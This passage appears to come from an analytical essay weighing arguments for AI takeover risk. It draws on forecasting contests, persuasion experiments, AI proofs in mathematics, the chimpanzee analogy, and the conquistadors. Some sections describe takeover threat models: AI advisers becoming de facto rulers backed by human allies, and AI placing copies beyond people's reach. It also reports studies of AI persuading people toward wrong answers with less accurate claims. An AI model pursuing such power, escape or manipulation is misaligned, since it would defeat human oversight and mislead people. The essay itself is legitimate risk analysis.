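Narayanan and Kapoor's first prediction has therefore survived so far. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander says he has thought about it longer than any of their other predictions without finding a decisive refutation. He treats it as a test of what to expect in other skills. If AI reaches the level of the best people and then levels off, that level may be special, and the same limit may hold for persuasion and research. If AI keeps improving, people should expect it to do so in other skills too. Writing in July 2026, he expected a good idea of the answer within a year and a decisive answer within two.

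The results of the last two seasons of FutureEval are consistent with a ceiling, but two seasons are very little evidence. Bots nearly closed the gap with the professionals after four seasons of no clear improvement relative to them. Someone who looked at the record in mid-2025 might have concluded that bots had levelled off well below human ability.

Small leads are also hard to detect. In spring 2026 the teams answered the same 99 questions, and the average score was uncertain by about 3.6 points either way. Narrowing that to one point would take about 1,300 questions of the same kind. AI could already be slightly better or slightly worse than the professionals without anyone being able to tell.

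Even a real plateau at the human level wouldn't prove that people had reached the limit of what can be predicted. AI systems learn from human writing, and on ForecastBench they see a human crowd's forecast before giving their own. A system that relies on the crowd will tend to be about as accurate as the crowd, even if better forecasts are possible.

Some evidence also suggests that the best forecasters aren't at the limit. The top bot of spring 2026 scored −4.5 against the professionals on its own, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Averaging in other forecasts can't improve on the best possible probability, so that bot had room to improve. The same reasoning applies to individual superforecasters if teams beat them, as Good Judgment says. This reasoning doesn't show that the teams have room to improve, and Narayanan and Kapoor's claim is mainly about teams. One test would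 be to combine the human and AI teams' forecasts. If the combination reliably beat both teams, neither was at the limit.

de Neufville thinks AI has room to improve because some of its faults look easy to fix. For example, bots often can't read web pages that people can. He also says that an AI system can do a week of his research in half an hour. One bot worked through Ethiopian election results in Amharic to answer a single question. This matters for the argument about irreducible error, because "the available evidence" is partly a question of how much someone has time to read. A system that reads a thousand times more may be working with a lower floor.

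Speed gives AI an advantage even if its forecasts are no more accurate than people's. Alexander got a forecast from an AI system in five minutes for $8, while hiring human superforecasters to answer the same question could take weeks and cost tens of thousands of dollars. The founder of one AI company told him that its system had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. A person might spend hours finding and researching one mispriced bet, but AI can do this for hundreds of markets a week. The founder didn't expect to repeat this, because easy money on Kalshi is limited and rivals with similar systems had started competing for it.

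Someone trying to gain power also needs to predict the effects of their own actions, which these contests mostly don't test. A plotter, for example, cares less about whether a government will fall than about whether a particular action would bring it down. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander 2026), researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute describe a test from about a year earlier in which AI did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts Alexander spoke to thought AI was still worse at conditional questions than the top superforecasters. A test now in development uses Freeciv, a strategy game that can be replayed from the same position with one thing changed, which would allow causal forecasts to be checked directly.

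For now, AI can produce forecasts far more cheaply and in far greater numbers than skilled humans, but with roughly no advantage in accuracy. Cheap, plentiful forecasts could be very valuable in finance or military planning, where someone has to make thousands of small judgements. But these results give little support to the idea that a machine could foresee its opponents' every move.

### Persuasion

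The second prediction is harder to test, because researchers cannot ethically try to talk people into ruining their lives. They have instead measured small changes in choices or opinions across large samples.

*Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger et al., 2025) came closest to a direct contest. In its experiment, some of the 1,242 participants took an online quiz, with money for correct answers, while chatting with a persuader who tried to steer them towards a particular answer. The persuader was either another participant, who earned a bonus for success, or the AI model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Quiz takers chose the suggested answer 67.5% of the time when the persuader was AI and 59.9% when it was a person. AI's lead was bigger when the suggested answer was wrong (45.7% against 35.4%) than when it was right (88.6% against 85.1%).

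In a narrow sense, AI was better than people at getting others to act against their own interest, since wrong answers cost the quiz takers money. But the experiment doesn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, which is about trained persuaders, such as professional negotiators or con artists. The human persuaders in the experiment were ordinary participants. The quiz takers also believed they were choosing the right answer, and misleading someone about a trivia question is much easier than getting them to hand over their savings or the password to a laboratory's computers.

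Hackenburg and colleagues published two studies in 2025 that tested whether more capable models are much more persuasive, as they should be if persuasion can be improved a lot and general ability is the main thing needed to improve it. In *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, they had 24 models write messages about ten American political issues and showed the messages to 25,982 people. The largest models were only slightly more persuasive than models a tenth of their size or smaller. Most of the difference disappeared once the researchers allowed for whether a message was coherent and on topic, and the best models' messages almost always were.

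A conversation is a better test of persuasion than a single message, because the persuader can respond to objections. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues had 19 models discuss 707 political issues with 76,977 people in Britain. Each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model added about 1.6 percentage points to its effect on opinion. At that rate, a thousand times more computing power would add about 5 points.

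Specific training and instructions made more difference. Training a model to persuade increased its persuasive effect by up to 51%, and choosing the right instructions increased it by up to 27%. Tailoring arguments to the individual did little. Filling the conversation with facts and figures worked best, but the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. Few people can check twenty claims during a conversation, even if they may know a rebuttal to one of them.

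These results are some evidence against the idea that an AI system could persuade anyone of anything. The effects were moderate and increased slowly with model scale. But the models tested were much weaker than those of late 2026, and computing power is a poor measure of the difference because developers also improve their methods. The studies also measured opinions after one short conversation with a stranger, so they can't show what an AI system could do over months with someone who relies on it for advice.

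As with forecasting, AI's clearest advantage is scale. A canvasser can talk to one voter at a time, while copies of a model can talk to millions. If one conversation in fifty changed a vote, ten million conversations would change 200,000. But the other side can use a model too, and a model that persuades people in the laboratory may not sway an election, because voters have to agree to talk to it. In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor noted that the widely predicted use of AI to manipulate elections had not materialised.

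### Mathematics

In mathematics, AI went from losing to the experts to solving some of their most famous open problems within a few months in 2026. In June, the First Proof project tested AI models on ten unpublished problems from mathematicians' own research. The best model scored 6 out of 10, and *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026) reported that AI still fell short of top human expertise. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* counted six or seven solutions as basically right.

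The contest's design guaranteed humans a perfect score, because the organisers chose ten problems that mathematicians had already solved. A list of problems that AI had solved first would have given AI the same advantage. The contest did show that AI couldn't yet do everything that specialists could do in their own fields.

Three months later OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. The problem is whether the equations of fluid flow can "blow up", meaning that a smooth flow reaches infinite speed. OpenAI's computer-checked proof shows that they can if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Live Science (September 2026), in *"Why would you ruin your career?"*, reports that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. That summer, according to Alexander,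 top forecasters had given AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium problem during 2026.

People also contributed, though how much is disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof that blow-up can happen without any outside force. Terence Tao (November 2026) discusses it in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...*. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also made with AI, appeared the same month. The hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers.

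Some of the best results came from experts working with AI, so these weren't purely contests between machines and people. They do show that much better results were possible than mathematicians had achieved by themselves.

Part of the explanation is that AI agents can be copied. Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours put in 880,000 hours, or about a century of continuous work in less than four days. An hour of an agent's work isn't the same as an hour of a mathematician's, and many agents probably explored dead ends or repeated each other. But mathematics can make good use of many parallel attempts because a computer can check a proof, so one success is enough even if the other 9,999 attempts fail. Developers can also train models on problems with checkable answers and get a clear signal each time.

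If ten thousand agents each forecast an election, nobody can tell which forecast is best until after the vote, and even then a single result reveals little about which agent reasoned well. In summer 2026, Wilson found that a team of all 274 bots scored −12.1 against the professionals, much worse than the ten best bots. Persuaders find out quickly whether they have succeeded, but each attempt needs a real person, who may not give them a second chance.

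The results in mathematics don't contradict Narayanan and Kapoor, who said that there were relatively few tasks like chess, where people are not near the limit. Mathematics now looks like one of them, and other work may be too if it consists mostly of thinking and someone can check the answer easily. Finding a flaw in software fits that description, since the attacker can run the attack and see whether it works, but keeping a coalition together does not. If AI's advantage over people is as uneven as these contests suggest, how much power it brings will depend on how far an advantage in tasks like finding software flaws can make up for the lack of one in tasks like keeping a coalition together.

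## Why humans dominate other animals

Proponents of AI risk often use chimpanzees to illustrate how intelligence leads to power. Chimpanzees are stronger than people, yet people decide whether chimpanzees have forests to live in. The usual explanation is that people are smarter. If that is right, something smarter than people could put people in the chimpanzees' position. It wouldn't have to hate people to do so, since most of what people do to chimpanzees is a side effect of farming and logging.

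The argument also doesn't depend on intelligence being a single quantity like height. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares agree that it isn't one. They argue that there is still a "clear and qualitative gap" between humans and chimpanzees, even though animal intelligence isn't a single quantity either.

People use the example to support both premises. For the advantage premise, it is a case of greater intelligence leading to nearly total control. For the speed premise, it suggests that a small change in brain design can produce an enormous jump in ability.

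### What the growth of the brain suggests

Yudkowsky (2013) gives the most careful version of the argument in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. A human brain is about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. If every gain in ability took exponentially more hardware, the human brain would have needed to be far larger than that. Yudkowsky thinks most of the difference in ability lies in how the brain works, because evolution can change the size of an organ quickly and would have produced humans much sooner if size were all it took.

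He also argues from the brain's energy use, which is about 20% of the body's total. Suppose a mutation lets the brain do the same work on 19%. If extra thinking were worth little, natural selection would keep the energy saving and brains would shrink. Human ancestors' brains grew instead, so improvements in how they worked must have made additional brain tissue more worthwhile.

He thinks the fossil record suggests that improvement didn't get much harder along the way. It took about 3.2 million years to get from *Australopithecus*, an early ape-like ancestor, to *Homo erectus*, and another 1.8 million to get to modern humans. He admits that these are just convenient names on a continuous record, but to him brain sizes, tools and campfires also seem to show steady or quickening progress.

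Evolution produced human intelligence despite being a very poor designer. A mutation that gives its bearer a fitness advantage of *s* has only about a 2*s* chance of spreading through a population of *N*, and takes about 2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations if it does. With a 3% advantage and 500,000 individuals, that is a 6% chance and about 875 generations. With an advantage a hundred times smaller, the mutation would almost certainly die out, and if it did spread, it would take about 87,500 of the few hundred thousand generations since humans and chimpanzees separated. So the improvements that led to human intelligence can't have become tiny. Engineers can also plan ahead, which evolution can't. Animals almost never have freely rotating wheels, for instance, because half a wheel is no use. If evolution could keep improving minds up to the human level, Yudkowsky sees no reason why engineers should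 get stuck there.

This is decent evidence against a limit just above human ability, but much weaker evidence about how much advantage a better mind gives. Yudkowsky concedes that very little can be inferred from the fourfold increase about the size of the returns, and that the returns may have levelled off recently, since Neanderthals may have had larger brains than modern humans. Natural selection also favours traits that lead to more surviving children, and John von Neumann, the mathematician he uses as his example of extreme intelligence, had only one child.

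### Knowledge that nobody works out alone

In *The Secret of Our Success*, a lecture on his book of the same name, the anthropologist Joseph Henrich (2016) argues that human success depends on tools, techniques and habits that earlier generations built up, rather than on individual intelligence. He says people often developed them without understanding why they worked.

His best-known evidence is what happens to capable people who lose access to this knowledge. In 1861 the explorers Burke and Wills ran out of supplies in the Australian interior, where Aboriginal people had lived for tens of thousands of years. They couldn't hunt or fish well enough to feed themselves. They copied the local practice of making bread from nardoo, a water fern, but left out some of the steps that make it safe to eat, and they died. Henrich (2023), in *How Culture Made Us Uniquely Human*, adds the case of 27 Americans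 who tried to cross the Isthmus of Darien in Panama in 1854. When their fishhook broke, they couldn't make another. They poisoned themselves with plants and a toad, and six died before a British party with local guides found the rest. Kay (2018), in a review of *The Secret of Our Success*, notes that neither the people who assemble Airbuses in Toulouse nor the people who can survive in the outback could do what the other group does.

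Tests on apes support the same conclusion. According to the Canadian research organisation CIFAR, chimpanzees and orangutans do almost as well as human toddlers on spatial reasoning, tool use, causality and quantity, but the toddlers are far better at learning from others. Toddlers are an odd choice for measuring the human advantage, though, because people get much smarter between the ages of two and twenty-five and apes don't. Henrich attributes this largely to mental tools that people learn, such as number systems, though growing brains presumably help. Collins (2016), in *Henrich’s The Secret of Our Success*, reports that chimpanzees have even beaten adult humans at remembering briefly displayed digits, but has reservations about concluding that humans have no advantage in raw brain power.

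If knowledge builds up socially, larger groups should have better technology, and there is some evidence that they do. Across ten island societies in Oceania, larger populations had more kinds of fishing tools, and more complicated ones. Rising seas cut Tasmania off from Australia about 10,000 years ago, and by the time Europeans arrived, its roughly 4,000 inhabitants had only about 24 kinds of tool. Aboriginal people on the mainland had almost all of these and hundreds more. Other causes could explain these differences, so Henrich and a colleague also ran an experiment. Participants learned to reproduce a picture with complicated editing software, then wrote instructions for the next "generation". Some learners could learn from five predecessors and others from only one. By the tenth generation, the worst performer in the five-predecessor group was better than the best in the other.

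Henrich's account also offers an explanation for Yudkowsky's evidence about the brain. In his view, brains grew because there was more and more useful knowledge to store and pass on. So the benefit of a bigger brain may have come mostly from learning what other people knew.

Intelligence still matters, because learning from others is itself a mental ability. Humans needed both a different kind of brain and a long time to accumulate knowledge. National Geographic's *Why humans stand on giant shoulders, but chimps and monkeys don’t* describes an experiment in which Lewis Dean of the University of St Andrews gave the same puzzle box to children, chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys. The children built on each other's progress, but the other animals largely didn't. Henrich himself told Harvard Magazine, in *What Makes Humans Smart?* (2023), that natural selection specifically shaped people's capacity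 for culture. Yudkowsky similarly argues that even if chimpanzees could transfer skills directly from brain to brain, they would probably never understand linear algebra.

### One mind against a society

If shared knowledge is the main source of human power, building an AI that matches one human brain doesn't achieve much by itself. Grace illustrates this with Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, and Bob, an average American today. Alice may spend all day getting a pot of water, and the most cooperation she can hope for is an occasional meeting of several tribes. Bob can order drinks from across the ocean, and he benefits from banks, instant messaging and millions of people whose work fits together. Even among people with access to the same technology, geniuses live much like everyone else.

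Risk arguments often go from "smarter than any human" to "able to invent better weapons than humanity has". Grace thinks this confuses a person with a society. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with von Neumann among them. She thinks a few individuals may have saved the project from taking twice as much work, but mainly by managing it. In her view, expecting an AI system somewhat smarter than von Neumann to outdo the whole project is a mistake "by a factor of about a hundred thousand".

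That figure is too high as a count of the people who did the thinking. Most of the people it counts built and ran factories, and Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, employed a few thousand. An AI system would therefore have fewer minds to match than the full figure, but it would still need the factories.

Grace allows for an exception in fields where progress depends on the best individual. If the best mathematician cannot solve a problem, a million mathematicians of the same ability may not solve it either, so a machine that is even slightly better than the best mathematician is ahead of the whole profession. AI's recent proofs of famous conjectures show how much this exception could matter. Weapons programmes are less likely to depend on the best individual, because they need many kinds of expertise at once.

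The same reasoning applies to how AI might gradually gain power. Someone twice as clever as their neighbours earns more and buys more of what everybody else can buy, but doesn't get a phone that is twice as advanced. Grace expects moderately superhuman AI to be in a similar position, selling its work into the economy and adding to technology that people share. If its owners keep the money, the AI system itself may gain very little.

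### Copies that share what they know

However, nobody will build just one AI system and cut it off from humanity's accumulated knowledge. Today's systems learn from a large part of what humanity has written down, and about ten thousand agents worked together to produce the Navier–Stokes proof. Grace largely accepts this point. Her best guess is that AI will easily beat people at absorbing humanity's knowledge and at coordinating, so it may be in an even better position than the simple argument from individual intelligence implies. Her objection therefore counts against a takeover by one slightly superhuman system, but not by a very large number of them.

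Yudkowsky thinks human societies are easy to outdo because they combine their members' abilities badly. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov played an online game against a "World Team" of more than fifty thousand people, who chose their moves by vote with advice from strong young players. A typical move drew about five thousand votes. The team played far better than its individual members could have, but Kasparov won after 62 moves. If the team's members had been AI systems, they could have copied the best player's skill to everyone else. Yudkowsky later acknowledged that Kasparov was reading the team's discussions during the game, which weakens the example.

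He applies the same idea to science. Multiplying seven billion people by the number of connections in their brains and how often these fire gives about 10²⁶ operations per second, but very little of this goes into research, because most people aren't scientists and scientists don't spend all their working hours on science. An AI project that avoided this waste could be competitive with much less computing power. It is less clear how much of the waste AI can avoid, because a project with ten thousand copies still has to divide up the work and decide which results to trust.

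Some knowledge is also missing from the written record. Henrich describes cooks in the Americas who put wood ash in their cornmeal. The ash releases niacin, which prevents pellagra, a serious disease. When researchers asked about the ash, the cooks said only that it was their custom. Factories also rely on a lot of know-how that nobody has written down. AI can learn such things by watching and taking part, if people let it.

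A deeper disagreement is over whether better sharing of knowledge could put AI as far above humans as humans are above chimpanzees. Perhaps the large gain came from being able to accumulate knowledge at all, a threshold that can be crossed only once. Yudkowsky answers that humans may have barely crossed it, since they have to explain things in words, while machines might transfer whole skills, like "thousands of mutually telepathic Einsteins". But he also considers the counterargument that going from no accumulation to a little could be a bigger gain than going from a little to a lot. He then asks why such rapid progress followed the printing press if speech had already brought most of the benefit. That progress suggests that better sharing kept helping, although the Industrial Revolution began three centuries after Gutenberg and had other causes.

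### A small change and a sudden jump

The case for a sudden jump in AI capabilities starts from how similar humans and chimpanzees are. In a 2021 discussion with Christiano, Yudkowsky says that chimpanzees have at least 95% of humans' "brain tech" but less than 10% of their impact. Human brains evolved for chipping stone axes and outwitting rivals, but they can also design nuclear power stations. He infers that a small improvement to a mind can make it competent in a huge range of new areas at once, and that AI developers might come across such an improvement.

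The main objection, from Christiano's *Takeoff speeds* (2018), is that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for science, technology or the ability to accumulate culture. Evolution can't look ahead to what will help distant descendants, and an individual who passes on knowledge barely benefits from it, even if the group benefits enormously. So it isn't surprising that evolution left some simple, valuable changes unmade for millions of years. AI developers are always trying to make their systems useful, so they should find such changes early, while the systems are still weak, and usefulness should rise more smoothly.

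Yudkowsky replies that the human case still proves such changes exist, whatever evolution was selecting for. That is true, but Christiano's objection is about when developers would find them.

Richard Ngo examines the objection in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* and finds it plausible but far from fully convincing. He puts the probability that simple changes would make chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture at about 50%, and the probability that people will continually pursue every simple, powerful change to AI at only 30%. AI researchers also overlook things. They neglected neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert critiqued them in *Perceptrons*. Since automated training does most of the detailed design, developers may also reward what they can easily measure and miss what matters, much as evolution did.

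Culture could also have taken off suddenly even if evolution had been selecting for it. If each learner has a 90% chance of copying a skill correctly, the first mistake comes after ten copies on average. At 95% it comes after twenty, and at 99% after a hundred. Small, steady gains in accuracy eventually let knowledge build up much faster than people lose it. An AI ability could have a similar tipping point. However, Ngo notes that while a partly competent animal dies, a partly competent AI system is already valuable because people can fill in for whatever it does badly.

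If culture caused the human jump, there is a further reason not to expect AI to repeat it. Before culture, each animal learned a great deal during its life, but nearly all of that knowledge was lost when it died, and evolution changed the next generation's starting point only slightly. Once people could build on what their predecessors had learned, progress was bound to accelerate. *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* argues that AI development doesn't have this structure, so the human case is a poor guide to it. AI systems start with humanity's accumulated knowledge, so they have already had much of the benefit. Something similar might still happen if systems began to pass on everything they learned at work to all their successors, but that would be a new development to look for, and comparing humans with chimpanzees doesn't show how large its effect would be.

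Recent AI fits Christiano's account better than Yudkowsky's, though a sudden jump in ability could still come later. In 2021 Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could describe a realistic AI system general enough to transform the economy but not general enough to go far beyond humans soon afterwards. Nobody has built exactly such a system, since the economy hasn't doubled in four years. But AI now does valuable work in many fields while remaining no better than skilled people in others, and it followed a long series of weaker systems that were also useful.

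### Where people differ from chimpanzees

The comparison with chimpanzees shows that one kind of mind can end up controlling another's future without being stronger or meaning harm. It is less clear that this happens whenever one mind is smarter. The forum post *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* points out that the animal kingdom has one great divide, between humans and all other species, rather than a general pattern of smarter species winning. There may be another divide between humans and some future AI, but the post calls this an open question and finds no good reason to be, say, 90% sure of it.

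People are also in a much better position relative to AI than chimpanzees were relative to humans. A chimpanzee that finds a rifle can't learn to make one, whereas people can often understand and use what AI discovers, even when they couldn't have discovered it themselves. People also build the AI systems, and can test them and decide what they can access. This protection would weaken if AI systems accumulated knowledge that people couldn't follow and didn't share it. A large society of such systems would fit the analogy much better than a single brilliant machine would. But even that society would start out in a world where people own the land, power stations and weapons, and chimpanzees never had a comparable head start over humans.

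## Whether the smarter side beats the side with more resources

People start with far more resources than AI, so AI could take control from them only if its intelligence made up for nearly everything else it lacked. Grace knows of no good reason to assume it would. Money, allies, social standing and a reputation for honesty also help people gain power, and AI systems may have none of these. They can't own property or vote, and many people distrust them.

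Grace uses two imaginary rivals, Charlotte and David, to separate two ideas. The first is that if Charlotte has more control than David now, she will have an even larger share later. The second is that if Charlotte is more intelligent, she will come out ahead even if David starts with more of everything else. The case for AI risk depends on the second idea, because the first would favour people, who start with almost all the control.

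Animals offer little support for the idea that the more intelligent side wins. Elephants are far more intelligent than gnats, but they don't control gnats and have no obviously greater control over their surroundings. This is a weak test, because elephants and gnats barely compete and elephants can't use their intelligence to invent insecticide. However, gnats are still plentiful even though humans did invent it.

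### IQ, income and political office

Among people, Grace finds that intelligence helps, but not enough to overwhelm other advantages. Someone with an IQ of 130 (the top 2%) earns very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than someone with an average IQ of 100. Ohio State University's *You don't have to be smart to be rich, study finds* (2007) gives the same range, based on $202 to $616 per IQ point. Zagorsky's published paper, *Do You Have to be Smart to be Rich?* (2007), puts the lower figure at $234, which would make the gap at least $7,000. These figures control for other factors, so they may understate the benefit if intelligence also affected those factors.

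Zagorsky followed 7,403 Americans for 25 years. Macmillan's textbook figure *Smart and rich?* shows a correlation of 0.30 between their IQ scores and their later income, so IQ accounted for about 9% of the variation in income. Zagorsky found no strong relationship between IQ and total wealth, perhaps because people with high IQs don't save as much.

More recent studies conflict on whether the link between ability and earnings holds at the top. Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023), in *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, used tests that 59,000 Swedish men took for military service. Ability and wages were strongly related overall, but above about €60,000 a year, average ability levelled off at one standard deviation above the mean, or an IQ of about 115. The top 1% of earners scored slightly worse than the men just below them in pay. But *Notes on the shape of the ability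 earnings relation* finds that the relationship gets steeper near the top. The Swedish result also covers only men in one country (University of Amsterdam, 2023).

Grace reports that elected representatives are only slightly smarter than average. In the Swedish data, differences in prestige between jobs such as accountant, judge and member of parliament were unrelated to differences in ability, according to Linköping University (2023).

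Being clever could help a lot even if successful people aren't exceptionally clever on average. Suppose one in a hundred very clever people becomes rich, compared with one in a thousand of everyone else. Very clever people are then ten times as likely to get rich, but if they are only 2% of the population, they make up just a sixth of the rich. Similarly, intelligence could be a large advantage to anyone who wants a seat in parliament, even if parliament is full of moderately clever people. Many very clever people also don't want a seat. Grace's evidence is about what intelligence typically brings people, and an AI system that aimed only to gain power might get more out of it.

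Another common reply is that people are too similar for these comparisons to reveal much. Grace answers with chess. By her rough figures, the best and worst players are about 2,000 points apart on the Elo rating scale, while an amateur is somewhere between 400 and 2,800 points above a player who moves at random. A player who is *d* points behind can expect to score

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(*d*/400))

points per game, with one point for a win and half for a draw. With a gap of 2,000, that is about one point in 100,000 games. People's abilities can therefore differ enormously, at least in chess.

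AI Futures Project's *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, also stresses how much people differ in skill. The most skilled person in a village of 100 is no match for the most skilled person in a city of a million. The essay uses this to argue that abilities beyond the human range are possible, but it also supports Grace's argument, because the more people differ, the more striking it is that the cleverest don't run the world.

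Ordinary chess doesn't test whether skill beats resources, because both players start with the same pieces. A closer test would be how many pieces the better player could give up and still win. Evidence from humans is a good reason to doubt that a slightly smarter AI system would easily gain power. But it is little help in predicting what an AI far outside the human range could do, since no human genius thinks thousands of times faster than other people or works as ten thousand copies.

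### How a few hundred men conquered empires

Tiny forces have sometimes defeated vastly richer opponents. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of the Spanish conquistadors, who they say turned fairly small advantages in technology and planning into dominance, despite having the same kind of brains as the people they conquered.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, developed the comparison in a 2020 essay, noting that he isn't a historian. He was answering people who thought an AI system would need more power than the rest of the world combined to take over. He added a third commander, Afonso de Albuquerque, who seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal.

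| | Cortés | Pizarro | Afonso |
|---|---|---|---|
| European soldiers | about 500, later 1,000 | 168 at first | usually about 1,000 |
| Target | Aztec empire | Inca empire | strategic ports |
| Time taken | 1519–1521 | 1532–1572 | 1506–1513 |
| Epidemic | during the war | before and during | none that helped him |
| Local help | 80,000–200,000 warriors | some Inca generals, puppet rulers | allies from local conflicts |

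Other counts differ slightly. *Conquest of the Incas* (Lakeman, 2025) puts Cortés's initial force at about 400 soldiers, against an empire of about six million people, and Pizarro's at about 180. Both forces eventually grew to more than a thousand Spaniards.

Cortés entered the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlán, as a guest, took the emperor hostage and tried to rule through him. He then had to march back to the coast to defeat a Spanish force twice the size of his own, which the governor had sent to arrest him. The capital rebelled, and in July 1520 his men fought their way out with heavy losses. They took shelter in Tlaxcala, an independent state that had long been at war with the Aztecs and had allied with Cortés the year before. When Cortés returned in May 1521, only about 1% of his army was Spanish.

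Pizarro captured the Inca emperor by ambushing him at a supposedly peaceful meeting, and then gave orders through him for months. Gaining control of the country took much longer. A later puppet ruler, Manco Inca, rebelled and wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements, and the Spanish did not establish complete dominance until 1572.

### Disease, allies and experience

People disagree about how much of this was due to disease. Smallpox reached the Inca empire before Pizarro. It killed the emperor Huayna Capac and his chosen heir, and two surviving sons fought a civil war over the succession. In Mexico it arrived after Cortés, with the Spaniards sent to arrest him, and killed his allies as well as his enemies. Kokotajlo thinks it helped the Spanish mainly by causing chaos they could exploit.

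If disease reduced an empire's strength by 90%, a force outnumbered ten thousand to one would still be outnumbered a thousand to one. But an epidemic that kills the emperor and much of his court can reduce an empire's ability to fight by more than the share of people it kills. Afonso is an important case because he had no plague or civil war to help him, and some of his enemies had more cannons than he did. But he only wanted to take and hold ports, and he had more support from home.

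Historians have also challenged the idea that a few Spaniards defeated a united people. A commenter on Kokotajlo's later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, cites the historian Matthew Restall's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* on the rivalries between indigenous peoples, who looked for allies against the strongest local power. The Tlaxcalans saw the Spaniards as useful foreigners to recruit against Tenochtitlán. After the victory, the Spanish mostly left local elites in place and collected tribute through the existing system, and they took much longer to establish direct control. Historians now reject the story that the Aztecs generally believed the Spaniards were gods.

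By the time of the talk, Kokotajlo had read more history and come to see conquest largely as diplomacy, in which conquerors persuade people to obey them and each victory brings allies for the next battle. Technology helped, but the Spaniards' guns took about two minutes to reload, and many of the men swapped their metal armour for Aztec cloth, which was more comfortable and nearly as good. Kokotajlo doubts that 500 local warriors with the same equipment and training would have conquered Mexico.

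Kokotajlo thinks the remaining factor was strategic and diplomatic cunning, which the Europeans had learned from experience. The Portuguese had spent more than a century seizing ports along the African coast, and Pizarro could copy Cortés. But if experience explains the conquests, they aren't examples of the smarter side winning. They still show that a side with few resources can win, which matters because part of Grace's objection is that AI would start with so few. Kokotajlo suggests that superior intelligence might give AI the cunning that experience gave the conquistadors. That is plausible for a system that learns quickly, but the conquests provide no evidence for it.

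Accumulating allies also explains how a small edge can have such large effects. If an army grows by half after each victory, 500 soldiers become nearly 100,000 after 13 victories. If it keeps losing more soldiers than it recruits, it disappears. A commenter on the talk compares this to wealth, saying that the richest people are good enough to keep running a business that can grow to the size of the world economy, though they aren't a million times cleverer than average. In such a process, a slight advantage can decide who wins, and how much the winner gains depends on how much is available.

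Empires don't keep growing forever, however. Another commenter notes that large premodern empires tended to reach about 60 million people, and that the Mongol empire reached about 110 million but split within a generation. Kokotajlo attributes such limits partly to slow communication and weakening loyalty, which may be smaller problems for copies of an AI system. He also estimates that between six and twelve other expeditions to the Americas failed, finding little and dying of starvation or something similar.

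For AI, the alliances are probably the most useful part of the comparison. Kokotajlo imagines a conflict between people with AI advisers and people without them. The side with the advisers wins, and by the end the advisers are the real rulers, with human followers who put down rebellions for them. An AI could start this way without money, legal rights or an army, as long as some people thought it would help them beat their rivals. Tlaxcala's leaders also had good reasons to ally with the Spanish, who later broke their treaties with their allies. But people today have a protection that the Aztecs, who could never have reached Spain, lacked. They can get to the data centres that AI runs on, at least until it has copies in places they don't know about or can't reach.

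### The comparison with corporations

Grace also thinks the argument for AI risk proves too much, because you can replace "AI system" with "corporation" and keep nearly every step. Corporations pursue goals, those goals differ from what is good for people, and nobody knows how to give them exactly the right ones. They can do far more than any individual can, and they seek power. They cause real problems, but people don't usually expect them to wipe out humanity. There may be good reasons for this. For example, corporations consist of people, or may not be smart or coherent enough. Grace argues that the case for AI risk then has to include those reasons and show that they don't apply to AI.

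Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* lists several such reasons. A corporation is much better than an individual at work it can divide up, such as designing an airliner. But if a company the size of Microsoft had tried to play Go in 2010, it could have done little better than to let its strongest player choose the moves. According to the article, corporate strategy is more like Go than like aircraft design, and companies are usually worse at strategy than their smartest employee. Hiring more people also doesn't make anyone think faster.

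Corporations also have internal and external limits on how ruthless they can be. Their employees have consciences and other interests, and can go to prison. If a company had a rival's chief executive murdered, the people who took the legal risk wouldn't get all the benefit. Governments, trading partners and other companies push back, and are run by people who are just as intelligent and think just as fast. AI might escape these limits if it could improve its own algorithms, think much faster than people and work with perfectly cooperative copies of itself.

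This is a good answer to anyone who says superintelligence couldn't be more dangerous than a big company. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent?* describes corporations as superintelligent only in a limited, collective sense, and Bostrom reserves the term "collective superintelligence" for groups far more powerful than any that exist. But accepting this answer also means accepting much of Grace's argument, because the danger comes from speed, coordination and the absence of equals, and a system could be smarter than any individual person without having all of these.

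*Governments pose larger risks than corporations* argues that Grace chose the wrong organisations. The governments of the United States and China are far more powerful than any company, so they are a better guide to what the most powerful AI might do. Governments have fought world wars and built nuclear arsenals, which weakens the reassurance. But this doesn't restore the original argument, because the danger from governments comes mostly from their armies and legal authority rather than their intelligence.

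### Power and people with tools

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that comparing the intelligence of people and machines is a mistake, and that power is what matters. People today differ little biologically from their distant ancestors, but their knowledge and tools give them enough power to change the climate. Compared with people who had no technology, modern people are already "superintelligent".

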